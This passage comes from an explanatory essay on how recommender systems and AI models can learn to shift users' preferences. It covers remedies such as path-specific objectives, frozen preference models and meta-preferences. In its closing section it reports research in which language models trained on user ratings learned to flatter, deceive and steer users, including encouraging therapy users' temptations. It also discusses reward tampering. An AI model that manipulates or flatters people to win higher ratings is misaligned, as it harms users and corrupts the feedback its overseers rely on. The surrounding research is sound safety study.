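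Oberman finds that two other safeguards help. Resetting reliance often enough removes the incentive to build it. An outside cap on $\varepsilon_t$ limits how much control the person can lose from that point on, though the guarantee is informative only if the cap is very low (below 5% in a setting with the same discount factor). Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice she has already followed.

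The model doesn't include changes in what people want, a topic left for future work, so these results don't carry over directly to recommenders. But a limit on preference shifts could fail in a similar way. Suppose a platform allows users' tastes to move by at most two points a month on a 100-point scale, measured from the month before. A steady drift of one point a month would pass every check and add up to 60 points in five years. Measuring from users' initial preferences avoids this, unless the company redefines "initial" whenever it launches a new recommender. Resets are also harder to apply to recommenders, since deleting someone's click history doesn't restore their earlier preferences.

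### Testing a penalty on real users

Nobody can observe real users' true preferences, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions of behaviour would give some confidence in the method. A stronger test would randomly assign users to a penalised or an unpenalised recommender for several months, then show both groups the same items, as Google did in its ad experiments. If the penalty works, the choices of users with the penalised recommender should have changed less. Surveys could be used to compare how happy the two groups were with the change.

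Engagement would probably fall during such a test. A/B tests as large as Kuaishou's could detect a loss one hundredth the size of the one in the simulation. A company that launches only versions that raise engagement would reject the penalty.

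## Can training remove the incentive to shift preferences?

Training can remove a recommender's incentive to shift users' preferences, at least in simulations where the designers can work out how users would otherwise have changed. It doesn't stop the shifts themselves. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that gives the recommender no reward for clicks it gains by changing users' preferences, whereas a penalty would subtract from its reward when it changed them.

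Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of football reports and 40% of political articles, and reading one political article would raise her click rate on politics to 70%. Over two recommendations, politics brings 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 expected clicks and football brings 1.0, so ordinary training favours politics. The new method scores the second political article at 0.4, her click rate if her preferences had not shifted. This lowers the total for politics to 0.8, so the new method favours football.

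Now suppose her click rate on politics starts at 60% and would rise to 80%. Politics scores 1.2 even when the rise isn't counted, so the recommender shows it, and her interest in politics grows. A large enough penalty would make the recommender choose football.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world's state *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for. For example, designers may have no defensible ranking of users' political views, or may think it wrong to build one into software. A part is *manipulable* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The rest of the state is *robust*, and the system may influence it freely.

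The method scores each action as if the delicate state had followed a default course. Let $Z$ be the delicate state (here, the user's preferences), $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards. In the notation used earlier for control incentives, the path-specific objective is to choose the $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,a}^{Z(\bar a)}\right].$$

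This is the total reward the system would get if it took action $a$ now and followed $\pi$ later, but the user's preferences developed as they would have after $\bar a$. In the causal influence diagram, using this quantity amounts to deleting the arrows into later preferences from the system's actions and from the user's recorded behaviour. No path then runs from the decision through preferences to a reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over preferences.

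In one example, an AI system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Ordinary training scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, so exposing him at all ten steps earns a total of 800. If every step is instead scored by the preferences he would have if left alone, the same exposure earns −1,000, and a longer horizon lowers the total further.

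Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting system doesn't intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why a system chose its policy, from a control incentive. But both require a path from the decision through the variable to a reward, so deleting those paths rules out both.

Designers can set the default in three ways:

- *A trusted policy.* They simulate how preferences would develop under some other recommender, such as one that picks items at random. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
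- *A rule for natural change.* They assume, say, that people's favourite topics become slightly more appealing over time.
- *A fixed state.* They score later actions as if preferences stayed where they are. This is reasonable if preferences change little.

If the chosen default depends, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, the incentive to shift preferences returns. A default that is inaccurate but independent of the action makes the recommendations worse without bringing the incentive back. Forecast errors matter more in penalised training, because a shift that the forecast misses isn't penalised.

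### The person on the path

To show how this changes behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues built a tiny environment in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. These are the payoffs:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
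| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans using a fixed default, in which the person stays on the path even if pushed. Under that default the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The lower reward is intended. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also make the standard agent take the long way, because its original plan would then earn −1. Designers could add that penalty here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write a suitable one.

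If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. The default restarts from the current state at each decision, so once the person is in the river, the short way does earn 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by mistake. It averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward, and 0.9 with the penalty for pushing included.

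This means a recommender can follow a taste that a reader picked up elsewhere, or one that the recommender gave her by accident. If a friend converts Bob, for instance, a path-specific system will keep him converted, just as a system with a one-step horizon would. Even a default of leaving him alone doesn't prevent this, because it changes only how the system scores later steps.

The clumsy agent also scores higher than a careful one, 1.43 compared with 1. A company that trained several path-specific recommenders and chose among them with an ordinary A/B test could therefore favour those that raised their scores by accidentally shifting users' preferences.

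### Back to the news simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulation in which Krueger and colleagues had found that copying the most accurate networks increased drift. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a news service may fairly build loyalty by serving people well. The networks still learned from real clicks, but the simulation chose which ones to copy based on how accurate each would have been if users' interests had followed the default.

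The experiment tested all three defaults: interests under random recommendations, interests under a rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step, and interests fixed at their starting point. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the experiment used 100 random seeds.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests by a similar amount, and the one with the random-policy default reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was comparable to ordinary training, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Computing the new scores added less than 15% to the training time.

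Context swapping, which moves networks between copies of the environment, did worse. At first it slowed learning, and users' interests drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate, and interests drifted more than under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues view it as a restricted form of the trusted-policy default. Context swapping only weakens the incentive, because networks eventually return to environments they have already shaped.

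Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift because they keep showing each user the same topics. Changing the recommender's incentive cannot remove drift that comes from exposure alone.

The test also covers only part of the problem. The incentive came from the copying, not from a recommender that plans ahead. Farquhar and colleagues also had the simulator's code, so they could calculate the default interests exactly.

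### A reader who clicked and didn't click

Experiments on a real platform generally can't measure the effects the objective depends on, except those that take a single time step. Suppose an app recommends an article on politics and the reader clicks. The click goes into her record, which affects what the app shows her next. Reading the article may also make her more interested in politics, but the objective counts only the effect through her record. Scoring the recommendation therefore requires knowing how a reader would behave if she had the record of someone who clicked and the interests of someone who hadn't. A company can randomise what people see, but no experiment can produce a reader with that combination.

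In a simulation, designers can set the record and the users' interests separately. Outside a simulation, they need further assumptions about how people change, which they can't fully check against the data. Farquhar and colleagues say weaker assumptions could sometimes bound the effects.

A cruder version might be practical. A company could judge new recommenders by the clicks of a group whose members change every day, like the one in Google's ad experiments. This would remove the incentive to change users slowly, but also the incentive to build loyalty or run a good serial, because nobody would stay in the group long enough for these to affect the clicks. A path-specific objective is supposed to remove only the effects that pass through preferences.

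Designers also have to decide which variables belong in the diagram and find a way to observe them, which is especially hard for beliefs and preferences.

### When unintended influence does harm

Removing the incentive to shift preferences protects users only if a recommender's accidental influence is unlikely to hurt them. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability*. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but withstands random fumbling and even use as a mallet.

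They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, since a single harmful example would disprove it, however many harmless ones had been found. Stability is also a matter of degree, because anything that can be manipulated can be harmed by some sequence of actions, and a system could stumble on that sequence.

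The risk is greatest when the actions that earn reward also tend to cause the harmful change. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong criticised incentive analysis on this point in their 2021 post *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a user's opinions carry information about the reward, a system may influence them systematically even though it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content she finds most interesting. A path-specific recommender would show it to her because she likes it now.

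Real feeds may shift users' preferences only as a side effect of showing them engaging posts. In an experiment, X's algorithm shifted some users' political opinions, and nothing in the results suggests that the shift was a means of increasing engagement. If it was a side effect, a path-specific objective would probably have allowed it.

A system that ignores changes in users can also harm them directly, because it ignores the costs of a change along with the benefits. In the earlier clickbait example, a recommender that plans two steps ahead avoids misleading headlines because a disillusioned reader clicks less. If the designers treat her trust as delicate and compute the score as if it stayed at its current level, the score no longer includes the later loss of clicks, and the recommender goes back to clickbait. They can avoid this by leaving trust out of the delicate state, but then the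 system again has an incentive to influence it.

### Frozen preference models

Everitt and colleagues proposed a simpler method a year earlier. The company trains a separate model of what a user likes, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Nothing the recommender does to the real user can then change its reward. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective with a fixed default.

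Training removes the incentive to shift preferences only if the model predicts what users would click with their original preferences. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must not include the effects of reading earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the app had offered it alone.

Ordinary click logs don't meet this condition. In the earlier example, readers who had seen part one of an investigation clicked on part two 80% of the time. A model trained on those logs may learn to predict 0.8 for part two whenever part one came before it. The serial then gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 predicted clicks and football gets 1.0, the same totals as with real clicks. If readers who hadn't seen part one would click on part two only 20% of the time, a model that met the condition would predict 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 clicks for the serial.

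*Discovering Agents* (2022) makes a more general version of this objection. If the model is trained on past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns to do. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, even though Everitt and colleagues' diagram shows no incentive to influence them. The diagram fits both ways of training the model, so it can't show on its own whether the system is safe. *Discovering Agents* concludes that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing the other variables don't depend on one another or on the system's policy.

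A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender and clicks on political content whenever it appears, while the recommender keeps showing her very little of it. The company could update the model from her recent clicks, but the recommender influenced those too.

Carroll and colleagues show that optimising for a user's initial preferences can not only serve outdated preferences but also restore them. If the company froze its model of Bob's preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the recommender would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovered by chance, it would convert him again, because the frozen model would still score conspiracy theories highly. Periodic retraining might not help, since the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

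The recommender can also push people away from the preferences it is serving. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimises for his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now rates every step −10. His change in preferences is only a side effect of giving him what he asked for, and the system gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues find that a default based on natural change has the same problem here, because Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if the system had left him alone.

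### Why remedies for reward tampering mostly don't transfer

The frozen model has a counterpart in earlier work on systems that corrupt their own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set out design principles that remove a system's incentive to do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans examined whether the four proposed designs would also prevent user tampering, and rejected three.

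The three designs are the counterfactual agent, the direct learning agent and the time-inconsistency-considering agent. The counterfactual agent gets its reward from the reward function it would have inferred under a safe default policy, so it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence it actually collects. All three designs rely on an assumption called *uninformativity*, which recommenders can't meet because clicks depend on users' hidden interests.

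The fourth design evaluates future outcomes with the current reward function, even though that function may change. In a recommender, this design is the frozen preference model, which Kasirzadeh and Evans think could work in theory.

Their objection to the other three doesn't apply directly to path-specific objectives, because Farquhar and colleagues allow the delicate state to affect everything else. But the difficulty returns as an estimation problem, because interests affect clicks and the company therefore has to estimate the clicks people would have made with different interests.

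Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest another way to remove the incentive, which is to combine several models that each represent a different group, such as users, content creators or society at large. Only the models for groups other than users would plan ahead. This would work if those models had objectives unrelated to engagement. But if the creators' model were designed to increase views, for instance, the recommender would again have an incentive to shift users' preferences so that they watched more.

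### Tests since 2024

There seems to be no published test of a path-specific objective in a realistic recommender. In the closest work, *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) compares recommenders that ignore their influence on users with one that plans for it. The users are simulated from real film ratings on the site MovieLens. Each film a user chooses pulls her tastes towards it, while her original tastes pull her back.

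The recommender never suggests a harmful film, which they define as one that the film database IMDb rates "Severe" for violence, profanity or any of three other categories. But a user can ignore the recommendation and pick any film, including a harmful one. The objective is the probability that she accepts the recommendation minus 100 times the probability that she chooses a harmful film. These are the average results for science fiction, once users' tastes had settled:

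| Recommender | Accepts the recommendation | Chooses a harmful film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans for changes in taste | 0.812 | 0.037 |
| Optimises for original tastes | 0.749 | 0.054 |
| Repeatedly re-optimises for current tastes | 0.742 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.385 | 0.129 |

The recommender that optimised for users' original tastes is essentially a frozen preference model. In all five genres tested, its users accepted fewer recommendations than the planning recommender's users did, and they chose harmful films roughly 17% to 46% more often.

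Chee and colleagues also proved that adding a penalty for harm makes no difference if the recommender treats tastes as fixed. Users in their model find harmful films only when they reject a recommendation, so maximizing clicks appears to be the best way to prevent harm. Treating tastes as fixed ignores the possibility that a harmless film may give someone a taste for harmful ones.

This result counts against ignoring preference change, but it doesn't fairly test path-specific objectives. The planning recommender did better because it moved people's tastes towards films they would accept and that were unlike the harmful ones. A path-specific objective doesn't reward that kind of influence, even when it helps. Chee and colleagues could reward it because they had a list of harmful films and a known rule for how tastes change. The path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody can specify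 which preferences are harmful.

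## Which preference changes should a recommender be allowed to cause?

Every remedy needs a standard for acceptable change. A penalty measures shifts against a baseline, a path-specific objective needs a default course for preferences, and the film recommender that moved people's tastes away from harmful films relied on a list of harmful films. People are often glad of the tastes they pick up, and someone may even join a music service hoping to learn to like jazz, so the simplest standard, allowing no change, would rule out changes people want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards in 2024 and found that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

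### When a person's preferences conflict

Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current one.

Carroll and colleagues, who give this example, define the problem more generally. Each state of mind $\theta$ has a reward function $R_\theta$. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when $R_\theta$ is used to score every step, including steps when the person is in a different state of mind. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach.

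It is unclear what the recommender should do in Bob's case. Normal Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while converted Bob wants to see them all the time. Better data wouldn't resolve this, because in the model, the designers already know exactly how each version of Bob would score everything.

### Eight answers

Designers who want to train a system anyway have to decide whose scores count. These are the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

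| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it gets right | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The person living through a moment scores it | Rewards changing her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Gives no credit for winning over later selves | Can lock her in, or lead her into a life she hates |
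| Natural shifts reward | The user's as she would have become without the system | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on improving on those changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system must leave her preferences on their natural course | Rules out influence | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Gives no credit for later gains | Allows influence that pays off at once |
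| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designers | Works if they choose well | They may choose badly, and serving that version can still lead the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves no version worse off by its own scores | Often permits only inaction |

They also worked out what a system would do under each objective in several small examples. The next table covers Bob, Derek (the would-be poet), a recommender that can use clickbait, and Diana (the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise). Bob starts out normal, and the system plans at least three steps ahead for him and Diana, except under myopic reward. The table leaves out privileged reward because its results depend on which version of the person the designers choose.

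| Objective | Converts Bob | Makes Derek a poet | Uses clickbait | Nudges Diana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes, while the user trusts it | No |
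| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

The columns for Bob and Diana are identical because the two examples have the same mathematical structure, so any reason to nudge Diana but not Bob has to come from something other than the scores. The scores may be incomplete, and a full account of what Bob and Diana want might distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues answer that getting such an account from people would be very hard. They are also less sure about Diana than about Bob, because she may be right to want some peace.

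Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence in all four examples, but they do so by choosing inaction each time. In the clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news, a default the paper calls somewhat arbitrary.

### Holding people to their first preferences

If every outcome is scored by the user's initial preferences, the system gains nothing by changing her mind, but it can gain by stopping her from changing it herself. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in* and illustrate it with a cooking game in which a robot helps a person make soup. Each dish takes three onions and one plate. The person enjoys a task more each time she does it, and at first she cares only about delivering plates.

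If she put a single onion in a pot, half of her interest would move to onions, and she would deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore tries to keep her away from the onions, even when using one would raise her score in the game. Under real-time reward, the robot instead gains by blocking the plates until she takes up onions, because there are more onions to deliver than plates. Neither objective leaves her free to find out which job she likes.

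Acting on a person's initial preferences can also turn them against those preferences, as with Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Suppose that before he starts, he would score each step of it at 10 (a made-up number). A system trained on his initial preferences would then get a reward of 100 for ten steps of poetry, while Derek, once living that life, would score the same steps at −100 in total.

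Judging by Derek's final preferences doesn't help. The policy that does best by that standard keeps him writing until the last step and has him stop just before the evaluation. Presumably this works because Derek regains his old ambition once he gives up poetry, and looks back fondly on a career that made him miserable.

### Natural change as the standard

Natural-shift evaluation uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This avoids some lock-in, because people's preferences also change on their own. But it rules out improving on the changes that would have happened anyway.

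Suppose a pupil would never have come to enjoy maths on her own. A tutoring program that teaches her to enjoy it is scored as if she still disliked it, so it gains nothing from her new enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building such a system. The standard also makes Derek a poet, so it doesn't reliably prevent harm either.

### A veto for every possible self

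Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow good influence without first defining it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that could exist thinks it at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward as scored by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

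Inaction always passes this test, and often nothing else does. Normal Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes nudges. Selves that only a manipulative system would create also get a veto. If a news app could teach Bob to check sources, the converted Bob might object, and his objection would count even if he never came to exist. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is conservative, but suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

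The test can also be too permissive, as in another of their examples. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His own score for the day falls from −1 to −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it too. ParetoUD allows this because the penalty for anxiety depends on which version of Charlie is scoring, so each version subtracts the same penalty from both policies. The scores then differ only because of the extra water, which every version approves of. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

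### Preferences about preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that penalties and path-specific objectives leave out what the user thinks of the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about another preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film and wishes she didn't. Meta-preferences can also be about future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A recipe app that brought this about would shift that author's preferences in a welcome way.

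People may also care how a change happens. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such concerns *preference-change preferences*. A reader might be happy for good arguments to change her politics but object to reaching the same views through a technique she couldn't detect. The draft EU AI Act of 2021 similarly prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

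To respect such wishes, a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also suggest that the system show users the preferences it has inferred for them. Someone who learns that her profile includes 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing mood.

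Ashton and Franklin raise the objection that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first, and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy.

A weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, as Franklin and colleagues warn. A reader who vaguely wishes to be the kind of person who reads poetry may still want her football reports.

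Kanwal and Tran turn ideas like these into constraints on what a system may do. Besides the limits on influence described earlier, they propose four:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's impulses, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she regrets the outcome when she looks back.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to worsen, on average, the factual errors behind her preferences.
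- *Empowerment* tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

A system can satisfy some of these constraints without serving their purpose. Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is content to live on fast food. Her inner coherence has improved, because her impulses and goals now agree. Reflective endorsement is also satisfied, because it uses her preferences at the end, when she approves. Kanwal and Tran want systems to support people's deeper commitments, but the formula for coherence measures only disagreement, which Alice can end by dropping the commitment. Epistemic integrity would block the change if the assistant had misled her about the risks. If it had only distracted her from them, the limits on influence would have to block it, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large those limits should be.

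### Authenticity

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) uses authenticity as the standard and focuses on two parts of it: acting on desires that you endorse on reflection, and understanding yourself well enough to know what those desires are. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but really wants to paint, falls short on the first. Until she realises why she is unhappy, she also falls short on the second.

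Recommenders trained on behaviour serve second-order desires badly. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked up because her spouse was talking, and the log is the same in each case. But recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting shows and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. By Brown's standard, a change like this can be good even if it is large and would not have happened without the recommender.

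A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her family. But the system picked the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to include an explanation of what "users like you" means, although engineers can't yet give clear explanations of the most complex systems.

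Appealing to authenticity doesn't fully solve the problem of influence. Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires, often in response to what others suggest. If a feed helps construct them, a person's sincere endorsement doesn't show whether she has discovered something about herself or absorbed it from the feed.

### Two selves who never change

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want even if the recommender hasn't shifted their preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

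In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until she has had enough. After each item, she wants to continue with probability $q$. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. But with probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, who moves straight on to the next one. If she opens the app, her expected net benefit and the expected number of items she consumes are

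$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. Take $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so that she wants five items on average:

| Chance that impulse takes over ($p$) | Items consumed | Net benefit to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

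As the content gets harder to put down, engagement rises and her benefit falls, until she quits altogether. The platform could also have reached six items by offering content that held her real interest for longer, which would have raised her benefit to 3. It can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

This is a problem for any standard that uses original or natural preferences as a reference point. If a company estimates those preferences from clicks, it may preserve the user's impulses, and its recommender could pass a test for preference shifts while still wasting the user's time.

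Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones. That choice about which self has authority is open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Many philosophers and economists define a person's real interests as what she would want with full information and time to think, but on this view even that definition needs her agreement.

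### Letting users say what they want

User controls seem to offer a way round these disputes, since each person can tell the recommender what she wants. Without them, she has to steer it through her behaviour, which can be hard work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone who wants calm music while she works but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for ten songs at a time and calm music for four. She has to turn the singer down more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the better choice for an algorithm that maximises listening, and she gives up some enjoyment each time. This is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead, and otherwise the algorithm ends up steering her. In the model, a button that takes a little effort to press and brings no other benefit makes steering much easier,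 because pressing it shows that she really objects.

Newer tools let people state their wishes directly. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) turns a request in ordinary language into predictions about which items fit it, then weighs these alongside the usual engagement signals. A company using it would still have to decide how much weight to give the request. In two user studies, *PILOT* (2025) tested a tool for designing feeds on the social network Bluesky. Quick reactions helped people steer while browsing, and written rules suited more deliberate choices. People also needed to see and correct what the system had recorded about them.

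It's unclear how many people would use such tools. Stray and colleagues reported in 2022 that many users see little value in platforms' controls. Brown replies that this evidence concerns weak controls such as "see fewer posts like this", and describes an experiment in which people could set hard-to-override screen-time limits on their phones. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This suggests that many people want to restrain their impulses when they have an effective way to do so.

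*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a 53-day trial in which participants made 248 changes to their settings. They clicked more often on standard recommendations than on a more diverse ranking, and the paper concludes that people prefer personalisation by default. That conclusion assumes that clicks reveal preferences, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues reject. The settings changes are better evidence of what people wanted on reflection.

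Controls can also narrow what people discover. House would probably never have asked for the playlists that changed how she saw herself. Brown suggests that a system could point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants more of it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) raises a similar concern that news readers who get only the topics they choose may miss informative stories. The paper describes letting readers edit their interests anyway, and reports finding no earlier research papers on news recommendation that used such declared interests.

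### Who decides, and when to believe the answer

Someone has to choose among these standards, and everyone who might do so has a weakness. Companies run the systems but earn money from engagement, and Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' wellbeing. Editors and regulators can consider effects on society that no single user would notice, but they may impose their own tastes. Brown discusses a proposal called middleware, which would let people choose an outside service, such as one run by a group of universities, to filter their feeds. Users would then choose who sets the standard, but they might choose a service that flatters them.

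It seems sensible for public rules to prohibit methods that almost nobody would accept, such as deception, and for users to decide which of the remaining changes they want. Kanwal and Tran add that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a shop that suggests socks needs less scrutiny than a feed that someone reads for hours a day.

Leaving part of the decision to users works only if their answers are trustworthy. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the views participants had just recorded. Many participants then changed their views to match the false record. A recommender that shows people a profile of their tastes and asks them to confirm it could have the same effect.

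*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the less its users' choices show about their welfare. It calls for disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and measures of wellbeing that don't depend on engagement.

A platform could also ask new users which changes they would welcome, ask them again a year later, and put the same questions to a random group who had used a different feed. If only the people who had changed approved of the change, the recommender might have produced their approval, but people who had learned to love jazz would give the same pattern of answers. To tell these cases apart, the platform would need evidence besides approval, such as whether people had picked up false beliefs, how well they were sleeping, and whether they still approved after a month away from the feed.

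## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained on user feedback?

Much of the problem carries over to language models, though the evidence is stronger for flattery than for changing what users want. In experiments with simulated users, models trained on ratings learned to flatter, deceive and steer them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering. Assistants can also change whom people want to ask for advice. But there seems to be no published evidence that a deployed assistant has learned to change its users because changed users rate it more highly.

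### A chat assistant compared with a feed

A chat assistant is a language model trained to reply to users. Companies usually train it on ratings from paid raters, and some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give. As with a recommender, changing users could increase the assistant's reward if their feedback trains it, it can influence them, they reward it more after they change, and the training process can detect the increase.

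An assistant probably has more ways to influence people than a feed does. A feed picks from existing items, while an assistant can write a new argument for one person and answer her objections. It may also remember what she told it last month, though it is less clear how much that memory adds. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which tailoring political arguments made little difference to their persuasiveness, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than generic ones.

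Using paid raters weakens the incentive to shift users' preferences, because the raters are not the people the assistant influences. The assistant also usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection is weaker if the raters hold the conversations themselves.

Training on ratings of single replies also weakens the incentive to shift users' preferences, because a reply gets no credit for later ratings, even if it made the user easier to please. Many companies also train in two stages, first fitting a model to people's ratings and then training the assistant to score well on that model. Carroll and colleagues note that this can act like a frozen preference model, with the same risk of holding people to their old preferences. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because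 he endorsed them at the start.

Users whom an assistant has changed may not give it better ratings. In a model of an AI adviser, Oberman assumes that they do, reasoning that someone who already defers to the adviser questions its answers less. But someone who relies on an assistant every day may also be angrier when it makes a mistake.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when users' ratings are its only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated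 the process with the updated model.

They used four settings, with conversations of one or two turns:

- *Therapy.* Users described a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
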